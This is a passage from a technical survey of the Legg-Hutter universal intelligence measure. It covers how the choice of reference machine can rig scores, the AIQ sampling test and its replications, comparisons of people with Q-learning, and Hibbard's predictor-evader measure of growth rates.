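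The simplest example uses an environment in which the first action determines all later reward. Action α leads to heaven (full reward forever) and action β to hell (no reward). Suppose this environment has a weight of 0.999 and the ordinary mix of all environments shares the remaining 0.001. Every agent that starts with α then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with β scores below 0.001. If α means "do nothing", an agent that never does anything gets a nearly perfect score, while a brilliant agent that starts with β gets almost zero. Within each group, the agents keep their ordinary order, but their scores differ by less than 0.001.

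#### The indifference prior

Another construction gives every agent the same score. It assumes that rewards stop counting after m cycles and, in the simplest case, that there are two possible actions, 0 and 1. Every program on the rigged machine begins with m extra bits, one per cycle. The environment receives the agent's action unchanged if that cycle's bit is 0, and the opposite action if it is 1.

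All settings of the m bits have equal weight, so for every program that rewards the agent for choosing 1 in some cycle, an equally long program rewards it for choosing 0 in that cycle. Whatever the agent does, the environment in effect receives random actions, so every agent has the same expected reward. A chess champion, a random agent and AIXI therefore all get the same score. The proof adds up the weights of all the programs for an environment, whereas Legg and Hutter count only the shortest.

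Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, for good reason. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, so if the lifetime m is a million cycles, even the simplest environment needs a program of more than a million bits. It also works only for the lifetime its designer chose. If the agent lives longer than m cycles, its later actions affect its score again.

#### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior does not need a finite lifetime. It can be built around any computable policy π, however bad. It gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mix as long as the agent follows π, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. It multiplies the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

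An AIXI that uses these weights follows π for as long as π's expected reward is above ε. If ε = 0.01, AIXI assigns a probability of 99 percent to the punishing environment. Disobeying π can then earn reward only in the remaining 1 percent of cases, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. AIXI therefore does better by following π whenever π's expected reward is higher than that.

Experience can't correct this belief while AIXI follows π. The punishing environment and the ordinary mix then predict the same observations, so those observations can't change the relative probability of the two. Only disobeying π would produce different observations, and AIXI expects too little reward from disobeying to try it. It may learn to predict the results of its own actions perfectly and still be wrong about the actions it never takes.

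Leike and Hutter apply this to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets only every third bit right, the dogmatic AIXI does too, and an agent that guesses by coin toss does better. In a choice between slot machines, the dogmatic AIXI can stay forever with any machine that pays something. An AIXI that maximizes only the next reward avoids the problem in the prediction task, because threats about later rewards can't influence it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case of a bad prior that keeps AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

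#### What follows for the score

Three corollaries apply these constructions to Υ. One changes the machine inside AIXI and keeps the machine used for scoring fixed. Ordinary programs can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, so we can choose such a program as π and give AIXI the matching dogmatic prior. AIXI then imitates π, which brings its score as close to the minimum as we like.

Another corollary keeps AIXI fixed and changes the reference machine used for scoring. We find AIXI's first action and build the heaven-and-hell environment so that this action leads to hell. We can then make AIXI's score as small as we like, while agents that start with a different action score close to 1. So AIXI can have the highest possible score on one machine and score near the bottom on another.

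The remaining corollary is that every computable policy, including "do nothing", scores within any chosen margin of the maximum on some reference machine. This machine makes AIXI imitate the policy. AIXI has the highest score by definition, so the policy, which does almost exactly what AIXI does, scores nearly as high. The dogmatic prior achieves this mostly by lowering other agents' scores, since an agent that soon departs from the policy loses its later rewards in the environment with nearly all the weight.

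Leike and Hutter conclude that Υ is "entirely subjective". *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) likewise objects that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. This claim is slightly stronger than the general theorem, which says that a suitable machine can bring any computable policy's score as close as desired to the maximum. If the agent's lifetime is finite, however, the right machine can make any policy optimal.

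Bennett (2023) raises a related objection to separating software from the hardware that runs it. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* argues that hardware determines what software does, so objective claims about performance require a theory that includes both, together with the environment. This objection applies more to AIXI, which Hutter defined as a rule for weighting programs, than to Υ. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework is a complete rule from histories to actions, so whatever the hardware contributes is already part of the agent. The reference machine affects Υ only through the weights of the environments, and those weights would still depend on it even if we described the agent's hardware completely.

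Each of these theorems concerns a machine built around an agent or environment chosen beforehand. The proofs rule out any general theorem that Υ is nearly independent of the machine, but they do not show that Υ would rank two real agents differently under two machines designed without any agent in mind, such as one based on Lisp and one based on Python.

### Rules for excluding rigged machines

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the size of the reference machine, measured for example by its state-symbol complexity, which depends on how many internal states and tape symbols it has. Such a limit would exclude a machine with the rules of chess built in. But the heaven-and-hell environment only checks one action and then repeats one reward, so a machine that favours it needs few additional rules. The limit would exclude that machine only if it were close to the smallest size at which a machine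 can be universal.

Small machines can also differ greatly from one another, as Vitányi's objection to using them for very short strings suggests. Limiting machine size leaves finitely many machines, but no one has proved that they rank agents alike.

Legg and Hutter expected that, at least for highly intelligent agents, swapping one simple reference machine for another would have only a minor effect on the score, because such agents can cope with a wide range of environments. They also reported that the ranking of their simple agents, from random to "two-forward", was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine.

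The argument is plausible for environments in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that learns quickly in nearly all of them will do well under most weightings. But the heaven-and-hell environment has two versions, one where α is the right choice and one where β is. They look identical until the agent has acted, so no agent, however intelligent, can reliably get the reward in both. If both versions have the same weight, either choice adds the same amount to the score. If one has a shorter program on the reference machine, it has more weight, so the best first action depends on which machine is used. The expectation of agreement therefore depends on the assumption that simple machines give the two versions in such pairs almost equal weight.

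In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) offer another defence, that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if they may first practise on environments sampled from it. Practice helps in the heaven-and-hell case if the agent tries α in one trial and β in another, because it then learns which to choose in the real test. But a dogmatic AIXI that treats its practice as part of one long life may obey its policy throughout and learn nothing about the alternatives. The defence therefore works for agents that explore, or that a trainer forces to explore. Practice also changes what the score measures, because the agent already has experience of the distribution it is tested on.

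#### Short interpreters in both directions

A more precise rule would accept a machine only if it and some trusted machine U can imitate each other with short interpreters. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* contains a good example of why both directions matter. In it, a machine prints a fixed string of a million coin tosses when given the program "0", and when given a program that starts with "1", it runs the rest as U would. This machine needs one extra bit to imitate U, so a rule that checked only that direction would accept it. But U needs about a million bits to imitate the machine, because the interpreter must contain the string.

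Leike and Hutter give upper limits for the interpreters of their own rigged machines:

| Rigged machine | Bits needed to imitate U on it | Bits needed to imitate it on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime m | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic prior, policy π, threshold ε | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself. The rule works well against the indifference prior because, for a lifetime of a million cycles, the construction needs a million-bit interpreter in one direction, which is too long to count as short.

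The rule works badly against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.001, the rigged machine can imitate U with about 10 extra bits, little more than one typed character. The number of extra bits U needs to imitate the rigged machine depends on the policy, and a policy like "do nothing" or "always turn left" has a very short program. So the rule excludes machines that favour a complicated policy, such as one with a library of chess openings, but can allow machines that favour a simple, stupid one.

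Tightening the rule further would help little. Even if both interpreters were only 10 bits long, the ratio of two agents' scores could still change by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. The rule also depends on starting from a trusted machine. If someone started from a rigged one, machines similar to it would pass the test. As Leike and Hutter observe, the rule only shifts the problem to choosing U.

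### The search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to avoid relying on a trusted reference machine by comparing how easily universal machines imitate one another. He started with the coin-toss machine, which can easily imitate an ordinary machine but is hard for an ordinary machine to imitate. He proposed that unnatural machines are, in general, hard to imitate.

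He turned this into a random walk. After reading a bit, a machine processes the rest of its input as some other machine would, so each bit leads from one machine to the next. At each step the walk follows 0 or 1 at random, unless only one of them leads to another universal machine. A single bit leads from the coin-toss machine to the ordinary one, but getting back takes a specific sequence of about a million bits. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled in the long run, those shares (a "stationary distribution") would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give probabilities that don't depend on any particular machine.

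Müller proved that no such distribution exists. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the chance of moving from the i-th machine to the next is 1 − 2^(−i). The chance of staying on the chain forever is therefore

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29

A walk that starts on the chain has at least this chance of never coming back, so the time it spends at each machine never settles into fixed shares. Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set starts behaving like one chosen universal machine whenever a chosen string appears in its input. But the resulting weights depend on the choice of machine and string.

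Müller also argues more broadly that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. If a set of machines has a stationary distribution, so does the set we get by systematically renaming all its outputs, and there is no mathematical reason to call either set the natural one. In his example, physicists encoding the state of a gas as a string of bits can list positions before velocities or the other way round, and the complexity of a given state depends on which they choose. His conclusion rests on an analogy and is not a theorem about every possible method, but no one has found a method that works.

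Action labels are also arbitrary, which suggests treating all labellings alike. This is harmless and even useful for a single swap of α and β that lasts for the agent's whole life, because it balances the two versions of the heaven-and-hell environment and an agent can still learn which label does what. But if the labels can change independently in every cycle, treating them alike produces exactly the indifference prior, and all agents score the same. Symmetry can remove some arbitrary preferences, but a measure of intelligence has to keep enough regularity for agents to benefit from experience.

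#### Averaging over machines

In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) considers skipping the search and averaging the priors of all universal machines, using weights he calls a hyperprior. He proves that every such average equals the prior of some single universal machine. Conversely, the prior of any universal machine, even a badly chosen one, is such an average for some choice of weights. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of machine with a choice of hyperprior that is no smaller. Young calls this a partial answer to the question of natural machines. If some machines are better suited to induction, what sets them apart must include a restriction on the weights.

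The proof concerns sequence prediction, where the hyperprior has an advantage because data can correct it. Each observed sequence shifts weight toward the machines that predicted it well. The total error exceeds that of the true source of the data by at most −log₂ of the source's initial weight. If that weight was 2^(−1000), the excess is at most 1,000 bits in total, or an average of a thousandth of a bit per sequence over a million sequences.

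A scorer could borrow this idea and use real-world data to choose the reference machine. The choice would then depend on the data collected, which people can at least inspect and argue about. This would not solve the agent's own problem, because a dogmatic AIXI would still avoid the actions whose results would correct its beliefs.

#### Machines that resemble the world

Others would choose a machine for its resemblance to the real world. Legg and Veness describe several options. On a Lisp-like machine, environments built from lists have short programs, so a developer would raise an agent's score fastest by improving how it handles lists. A machine like Prolog, a language for logical rules, would give more weight to logically structured environments. Very simple machines give more weight to small mathematical and logical puzzles like those in IQ tests. A complex machine might have three-dimensional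 space and elementary physics built in, so that each challenge had a weight close to its probability in real life. Legg and Veness think this would be better calibrated but far harder to develop. A language model trained on human writing could be another way to get such weights.

Hibbard took a similar view and suggested writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because a physical world described by numbers often responds to similar actions in similar ways. He also proposed setting a minimum program length, so that a few environments with very short programs could not dominate the score.

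*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message would be the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. The paper also reports that Ray Solomonoff, who invented this kind of induction, had found an objective universal machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He considered subjectivity a desirable and necessary part of the theory.

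Building knowledge of our world into the reference machine makes sense for a forecaster, who benefits from any true knowledge it contains. When the machine is used to measure intelligence, that knowledge also determines which skills count. The resulting score could be very informative about agents that must act in our world. But someone would have to decide which features of the world to include, so the score would no longer be the measure that Legg and Hutter justified by computation alone, independent of any particular culture or species.

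### Comparisons that hold on every machine

One could also accept only the results that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach to a physical theory based on Solomonoff's probabilities, and counts as predictions only what doesn't depend on the choice of machine. Algorithmic information theorists have long worked this way, and many results about long sequences meet this standard.

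The ranking of any two agents depends on the reference machine if their behaviour differs at a point they can both reach. For any such pair, Leike and Hutter's argument about Pareto optimality gives an environment that favours whichever agent we choose. Hibbard's construction then gives a machine on which this environment decides almost the entire score, so the chosen agent ranks higher. Repeating the steps with an environment that favours the other agent gives a machine with the opposite ranking. For a related reason, Alexander doubts that anyone will prove interesting structural properties of Υ. He expects that such a property would either depend on the particular choices in the definition or be too general to be informative.

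Some properties of a single agent hold for every reference machine. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. AIXI discounts later rewards, so it has to start collecting rewards before it has learned enough, and its initial bias persists. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more. In every computable environment, the gap between the reward it can expect and the best available from its current position, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

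An agent can meet this guarantee by falling into a trap, because the best reward available there is very low and easy to match. BayesExp also has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. And an agent either meets the guarantee or doesn't, so it can't be used to measure growth.

Legg and Hutter, who founded the theory, have not given it up despite these problems. They are among the coauthors of *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a continuum of machine intelligence from human level to Universal AI, the ideal that AIXI formalizes. *From AGI to ASI* calls this endpoint theoretically well understood. That is true once a reference machine is fixed, but the AIXI defined by one machine can have nearly the lowest score on another.

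How much ordinary agents' scores differ between ordinary reference machines is a question for experiment, and there is little evidence so far. Legg and Veness tested several learning programs on one simple reference machine and varied some of its details, such as the number of symbols and the order of its outputs. The results stayed qualitatively the same. They call this a single data point, but take some hope from it because this was the first and only machine they tried. Changing the details of one machine is a much milder test than replacing it with an unrelated one, and they note that others still need to build and test more machines.

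## Estimating an uncomputable score by sampling

No program can calculate Υ exactly, so Legg and Veness had to use an approximation in their experiment. How far anyone can trust such an approximation depends on in what sense Υ is uncomputable.

### Lower bounds without error bars

Legg and Hutter number the environments in a fixed list and define the complexity of an environment as K of its number. If an agent is a program, a computer can work through this list in rounds. In round t it takes the first t environments, estimates K for each number by the method Vitányi describes, with a limit of t steps per program, and lets the agent play for t steps in each environment. It then adds up the rewards, using the current weights. The estimates of K never rise in later rounds, so the weights never fall. Rewards are never negative, so further play cannot reduce the total. The total therefore never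 falls, and it eventually comes as close to Υ as we like. Some environments in the list may stall instead of responding, and no procedure can identify them all, but the method still works if it counts only the rewards they gave before stalling.

The computer can't supply a margin of error that shrinks to zero. We can show this by building, for any program p, an environment that runs p one step per cycle, gives no reward while p is running, and gives a reward of 1 in the cycle in which p stops. If p is n bits long, this environment has a complexity of at most n + c bits, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p. It adds at least 2^(−(n + c)) to every agent's score if p ever stops, and nothing otherwise.

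Suppose we had a margin of error that shrank to zero. We could wait until it fell below 2^(−(n + c)) and check whether p was still running. If it was, it would never stop, because the reward for stopping would push the score outside the margin. We could then determine whether any given program ever stops, which no general procedure can do. For the same reason, the time needed for each further digit of accuracy grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The margin given by 1 minus the running total is always valid, but it never shrinks to zero.

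Lower bounds are least useful for comparing agents. Suppose a long computation shows that agent A scores at least 0.15 and agent B at least 0.18. Given only these bounds, B's lead could be anything from −0.82 to 0.85, and B's score could be anything from 0.18 to 6.7 times A's. More computing raises both bounds, but the gap between them can widen, narrow or change sign, and no finite run can show that the last such change has happened. In Alexander and Hutter's version with punishments, a finite run doesn't give even a lower bound, because later cycles can subtract from the total.

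Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be sound even if no test captures it fully, and they compare Υ to the definition of randomness. In algorithmic information theory, a string is random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. K is uncomputable, so nobody can certify a long string as random. Statisticians test for particular defects, such as too many sevens or too few long runs. A string with such a defect has a shorter description, but a string that passes these tests may also have a short description, as the digits of π do.

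This is a good defence of the definition, but it is little help to someone who needs numbers. People who use random digits usually need only a yes-or-no answer, and "passes every known test" is often good enough. Someone who wants to know whether a machine's intelligence has doubled needs two scores and a limit on the error in each. The usual tests of randomness also can't establish the equivalent claim, that one string is twice as random as another.

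### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Random sampling is hard to apply to this score because playing an environment to its end can take forever. If we could draw environments with the right probabilities and finish each one, the average reward would estimate the score with an ordinary statistical margin of error, just as a thousand interviews let pollsters estimate the opinions of millions of people.

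Legg and Veness called their test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They draw each program by choosing random bits until the program is complete, so a given program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n). The sampling itself does the weighting, and the score is a plain average over the N programs drawn:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × (π's result in program 1 + … + π's result in program N)

This method counts every program that produces an environment, not only the shortest, and doesn't require calculating complexity. The C-test, an earlier test based on predicting sequences, did require this calculation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

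Legg and Veness use BF, a language by the programmer Urban Müller, as their reference machine. Its eight instructions move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, read an input, write an output, and begin or end a loop. To allow for chance, Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's latest and earlier actions from an input tape. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. For example, a program that only reads a symbol and writes it out again rewards the agent according to the action it chose, so an agent can find the best action by trying them all.

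To keep the test finite, the tester discards any program that needs more than 1,000 steps to answer in any cycle, even if it would eventually have stopped. About 90 percent of programs stay within the limit. The tester also removes pointless code, such as adding 1 and immediately subtracting it, and discards programs that never read an action or never write an output. The first bit of each program determines whether the test flips the sign of all its rewards, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of zero.

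Legg and Veness also dropped the rule that total reward can't exceed 1, because they had no way of knowing whether a program would obey it. Instead, they counted all rewards equally over a fixed number of cycles, up to 100,000. They decided against discounting because it gives the least weight to the late cycles, when an agent has learned the most.

Under these rules the score is no longer universal, because an environment that computes too slowly or gives rewards too late contributes nothing. AIQ's error bars therefore describe uncertainty about the truncated score, not its distance from Υ. Legg and Veness raised the time limit and saw no measurable effect, which suggests that the limit mattered little for the programs they sampled, but no finite increase can rule out a change at a higher limit.

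With a time limit, the invariance theorem also no longer guarantees that an environment's weight changes by at most a fixed factor between machines. A machine needs extra steps as well as extra bits to imitate another, so an environment that responds in 900 steps on one machine may take 5,000 on another and drop out of the test. Its weight then falls to zero, however short the interpreter is.

#### Reducing the noise

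With plain sampling, halving the margin of error takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness used several standard techniques to reduce the number needed. They sorted programs into groups, by length and by whether they contained certain patterns of instructions, and drew more from the groups whose results varied most, while keeping each group's correct weight in the average. This made the test roughly four times as efficient. They also ran every program twice, with and without the change of sign, so that lucky rewards in the two runs tended to cancel out. For most agents, this improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5.

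They recommend comparing two versions of an agent by running both on the same programs and estimating the difference directly, so that neither gets an easier sample. This largely solves the problem of comparing two lower bounds, but only for the truncated score. A plain sample is also likely to miss rare environments. An environment with a weight of one in a million has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing among 10,000 programs, so a test of that size would usually miss any skill specific to it.

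#### The agents and their order

Legg and Veness compared six agents. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores its observations. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keep a table that estimates the long-run value of each action after each observation. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also credits earlier actions for a reward, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating random futures.

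After 100,000 cycles the agents ranked, from lowest to highest, Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as the experimenters had expected. In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its complex model takes longer to learn. The tester's choice of trial length can therefore determine which of two agents ranks higher, a dependence that Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid.

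More planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Letting its model use a longer history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, although the error bars were too wide to be sure. Legg and Veness suspected that longer histories might help only in trials of more than 50,000 cycles.

### What the replications changed

Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiments with newly drawn programs. With the standard settings, the order of the agents by best score stayed the same. The scores themselves, on the scale from −100 to 100, changed as follows:

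| Cycles per trial | Largest change among Freq and the three Q-learners | Change for MC-AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| 3,000 | −0.3 | +2.5 |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| 30,000 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| 100,000 | −1.1 | −4.3 |

The margins of error were about 0.6 or 0.7 points for the simpler agents and just under 2 for MC-AIXI. The simpler agents therefore scored almost the same as before. MC-AIXI did better in short trials and worse in long ones, but Vadinský didn't know which settings the original experiment had used.

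Those settings greatly affect the score. Vadinský tried 840 combinations for MC-AIXI, and they averaged 47.5 points in trials of 100,000 cycles. The weakest group, which planned only one cycle ahead and kept exploring at a constant rate, among other handicaps, averaged 26.8, and the strongest averaged 51.9. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, each combination is a different agent. "The AIQ of MC-AIXI" therefore means the best score anyone has found for it, which may rise when a tester tries more settings, even if nobody improves the algorithm.

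The replication also weakened the evidence that rankings stay the same under small changes to the reference machine. Vadinský varied the number of symbols on the tape from 2 to 20, as Legg and Veness had done. As the number of symbols increased, and with it the number of possible actions, every agent's score fell except Freq's. MC-AIXI's score fell especially sharply, and the ranking of the agents changed. This may be because the agents' settings suited five symbols too closely. If so, the score reflects both the agent's general ability and how well someone tuned it to one machine.

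Larger observations, by contrast, made no significant difference to average scores. This could mean that the agents cope well with them, or that observations matter little in the test. Vadinský identified types of programs that provide no observation, give rewards purely by chance, or overwrite the agent's action with a random symbol. Such programs take up testing time but reveal little about an agent's ability to learn.

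In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), the published version of this work, Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings. The differences between agents were small, and the environments may not be complex enough to bring out larger ones. Even so, in a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský called AIQ the most suitable candidate at the time for a practical test.

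In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) applied AIQ to two methods that learn with neural networks, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimization. Given enough training, both reached maximum scores comparable to those of classical Q-learning, a method from 1989. With little training, the differences were large, and both methods started from a lower level than Q-learning. According to the code notes in xvado00's *AIQ-POA*, numerical errors noticeably impaired both methods when they updated after very few steps.

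The similar maximum scores may mean that the newer methods are no better at general learning, or that BF programs don't require what neural networks do well, such as finding patterns in images. AIQ scores alone can't determine which explanation is right. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) extended the work to a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. All these agents learn each environment from scratch, unlike large language models, which bring knowledge from their training to a new task.

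### A test that adapts to the test-taker

A year before AIQ, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) proposed a test for any system, biological or artificial, slow or fast. They called it an "anytime" test because a tester could stop it at any moment and get a score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

They worried that sampling environments by simplicity would keep producing the same trivial ones. They estimated that environments of four bits or less would carry about 95 percent of the weight. Legg and Veness's sample of BF programs was less concentrated on very short ones, partly because Legg and Veness had discarded many trivial programs. Almost 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and a significant share had 20 or more. Many environments looked incomprehensible to the experimenters once the programs reached 30 symbols.

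Hernández-Orallo and Dowe changed the definition to use a finite number of environments and cycles, and replaced K with a form of Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of running time to program length. An environment that takes a million steps to respond counts as about 20 bits more complex than one with a program of the same length that responds in a single step. Slower environments therefore lose weight gradually, whereas AIQ discards them at a fixed limit.

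They also require environments to be "reward-sensitive", meaning that at every point the agent has at least two courses of action that would earn different rewards within a set number of cycles. This excludes Leike and Hutter's environment in which the first action leads to heaven or hell, because nothing the agent does afterwards changes its reward. It even excludes draughts, where a player can reach a position in which every move loses. The designer can fix this by giving more points for losing later. But the rule still allows irreversible mistakes. If rewards varied between 0.99 and 1 in heaven and between 0 and 0.01 in hell, the environment would pass, even though the first action would determine nearly all of the agent's reward.

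Even with these changes, the choice of environments affects the ranking. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe four imaginary agents whose rewards vary in different ways as environments become more complex. In an unweighted average over environments of increasing complexity, agents 1, 3 and 4 tie at 0.2 and agent 2 gets 0.15. If simple environments count most, as in Υ, agent 4 comes first, followed by agents 2, 1 and 3.

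Their solution is to match the complexity of the environments to the agent's level, as computerized exams do for students, to avoid giving agents tasks that are trivial or hopeless for them. However, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports early results in which both the difficulty of the exercises and the estimated score swing widely before settling at the agent's level.

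Adaptation also makes scores harder to compare, because agents of different ability face different environments. Computerized exams solve this by testing each question on many people to measure its difficulty. A measure meant to work without a population has to rely on calculated complexity instead. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves point out that a complex environment isn't always difficult. Its complexity may appear only after one particular sequence of n actions out of 2ⁿ, so almost every agent encounters only simple patterns. Two agents could then reach the same level of complexity after facing tasks of very different difficulty.

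### People against a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of this test to people and to a Q-learning program. The people were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers, aged 20 to 50, from a university department.

Each exercise took place on a map of cells with randomly chosen connections. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved around the map in a repeating pattern and left rewards in the cells they visited, positive for Good and negative for Evil. The player could see the whole map but had to work out which figure was which and where it would go next. Each test had seven exercises, ranging from 3 cells and 20 moves to 9 cells and 80 moves. The test took about 20 minutes and had 350 moves in total. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull would have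 revealed which figure was Evil. The program received the cell contents as data.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the Q-learning program averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), but 20 pairs of results can't show that the two performed equally well. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference from about 0.05 in favour of people to about 0.09 in favour of the program.

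The program had an advantage before the test began. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen its learning rate and discount factor by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, for a total of four billion steps in the same kind of environment. The program still started the test with an empty table, but its settings already suited the task, while the people had only written instructions.

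Both the program and the people did tend to earn less on more complex patterns. The experimenters estimated each pattern's complexity by compressing it, and the correlation between complexity and earnings was −0.44 for the program and −0.26 for the people. So a test can give sensible results within each group and still fail to place people and machines on a common scale. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues drew the same conclusion, and noted that fairly simple programs can also do well on IQ tests.

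The experimenters did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They were using human superiority to check a measure that was supposed to do without human standards. The result could also mean that people are not especially good at following arbitrary patterns, much as Legg and Hutter had suggested that a human's Υ might not be very high. We can't tell from the experiment which reading is right, because its environments were so far from the full class. Good and Evil repeated fixed patterns whatever the player did, and the experimenters did not generate the environments with a universal programming language. Legg and Veness suspect that the simple random structure of the patterns suited algorithms better than people.

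Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted future tests to give more weight to environments that react to the player, involve other agents and let knowledge build up from one task to the next. Random programs would take far too long to produce agents with social behaviour, so *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* discusses populating the environments with the algorithms under evaluation. That would make the environments richer, but an agent's score would depend on which other agents took part, as an Elo rating does.

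## Measures that rank agents without weighting environments

Υ and the tests based on it average an agent's results across environments, so someone has to decide how much each environment counts. Two proposals avoid averaging. One scores an agent by the hardest class of opponents it can beat in a simple game, and the other ranks agents by an imaginary election in which the environments are the voters.

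### A prediction game

Hibbard proposed the game-based measure in 2011. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) explains it and corrects a small error in the original. Two programs, a predictor and an evader, play an endless series of rounds. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and then each sees the other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the digits match; otherwise the evader wins. The predictor beats the evader if it wins every round from some round onward.

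The outcome depends largely on computing time. An evader with enough time can simulate the predictor, work out its next digit and choose the opposite, so it never loses a round. A predictor with enough time can win instead. Alexander and Hibbard describe one that searches a list of all programs for the first that could have produced the evader's digits so far within a time limit, then predicts that program's next digit. Each program can cause at most one mistake, because it then fails the check in every later round. The evader's own program is on the list, so if the evader keeps within the time limit, the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes.

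Hibbard therefore sorted evaders by running time, meaning the largest number of steps an evader may need to choose a digit after n rounds. He used a published list of the "primitive recursive" functions, which include n², 2ⁿ and almost every other function of whole numbers that people use. Level m of his hierarchy contains every evader whose running time eventually stays below a limit set by the first m functions on the list. A predictor's score is the highest level at which it beats every evader. The score is 0 if there is no such level, and infinite if the predictor beats every evader at every level.

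This score needs no weights, and early mistakes don't lower it. The list-checking predictor recovers from a wrong guess whatever the evader does in response, so it can't fall into a trap like the choice between heaven and hell. But the score doesn't reflect how long learning takes. A predictor that makes two mistakes can have the same score as one that makes a billion, so no finite record of play can establish a predictor's score.

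Alexander and Hibbard proved that no procedure can always determine which of two predictors scores higher, even by reading their programs. They constructed a predictor that plays like a weak one until some given program stops, and like a stronger one from then on. This predictor outscores the weak one only if the program stops, which no general procedure can determine.

### Growth rates of functions

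Alexander and Hibbard find two separate ideas in this measure. One is to judge a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it beats can grow. The other is Hibbard's way of measuring that growth, by position on a list. "Growth rate" here means how quickly an evader's running time rises as the game gets longer. It does not refer to a rise in intelligence, and a predictor that never changes has one fixed score.

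A function's position on the list is arbitrary. Suppose that predictor A beats every evader whose running time grows like n² or more slowly, B does the same up to n³, and C up to 3ⁿ. Each loses to some evader slightly slower than those it beats. If the list began with n², n³ and 3ⁿ, followed by functions that grow much too fast for C, the predictors would score 1, 2 and 3. If 3ⁿ came first, A and B would both score 0 and C would still score 3. Reordering can create ties and change every gap, but it can't put A above C, because C beats every evader that A beats. Alexander and Hibbard concede that a lead of one point on Hibbard's scale means little.

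One of several possible replacements is "big-O" notation, which computer scientists usually use to sort functions into nested classes. It ignores constant factors, so 5n² belongs with n². A is then in the class for n², and B is in the classes for both n² and n³. This is precise and familiar, but it gives a classification instead of a number.

Alexander and Hibbard score predictors with ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and, much later, ω², ω³ and ω^ω. A hierarchy assigns a function to each ordinal. In the "slow-growing" hierarchy, ordinal 0 gets the function that is always 0, and each next ordinal gets the previous function plus 1. An ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor, so the builder picks a sequence of ordinals that climbs towards it, here 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and takes the value at n from the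 function for the n-th ordinal in the sequence. This gives n for ω, n² for ω² and nⁿ for ω^ω. The "fast-growing" hierarchy starts from n + 1, and each next function applies the previous one n times, which gives 2n, then n × 2ⁿ, and then a far larger function. A predictor's score is the smallest ordinal that is at least as high as every level it has mastered.

| Predictor | Beats all evaders up to | Loses to one that needs about | Slow-growing score | Fast-growing score |
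|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | n² | n^2.5 steps | ω³ | 1 |
| B | n³ | n^3.5 steps | ω⁴ | 1 |
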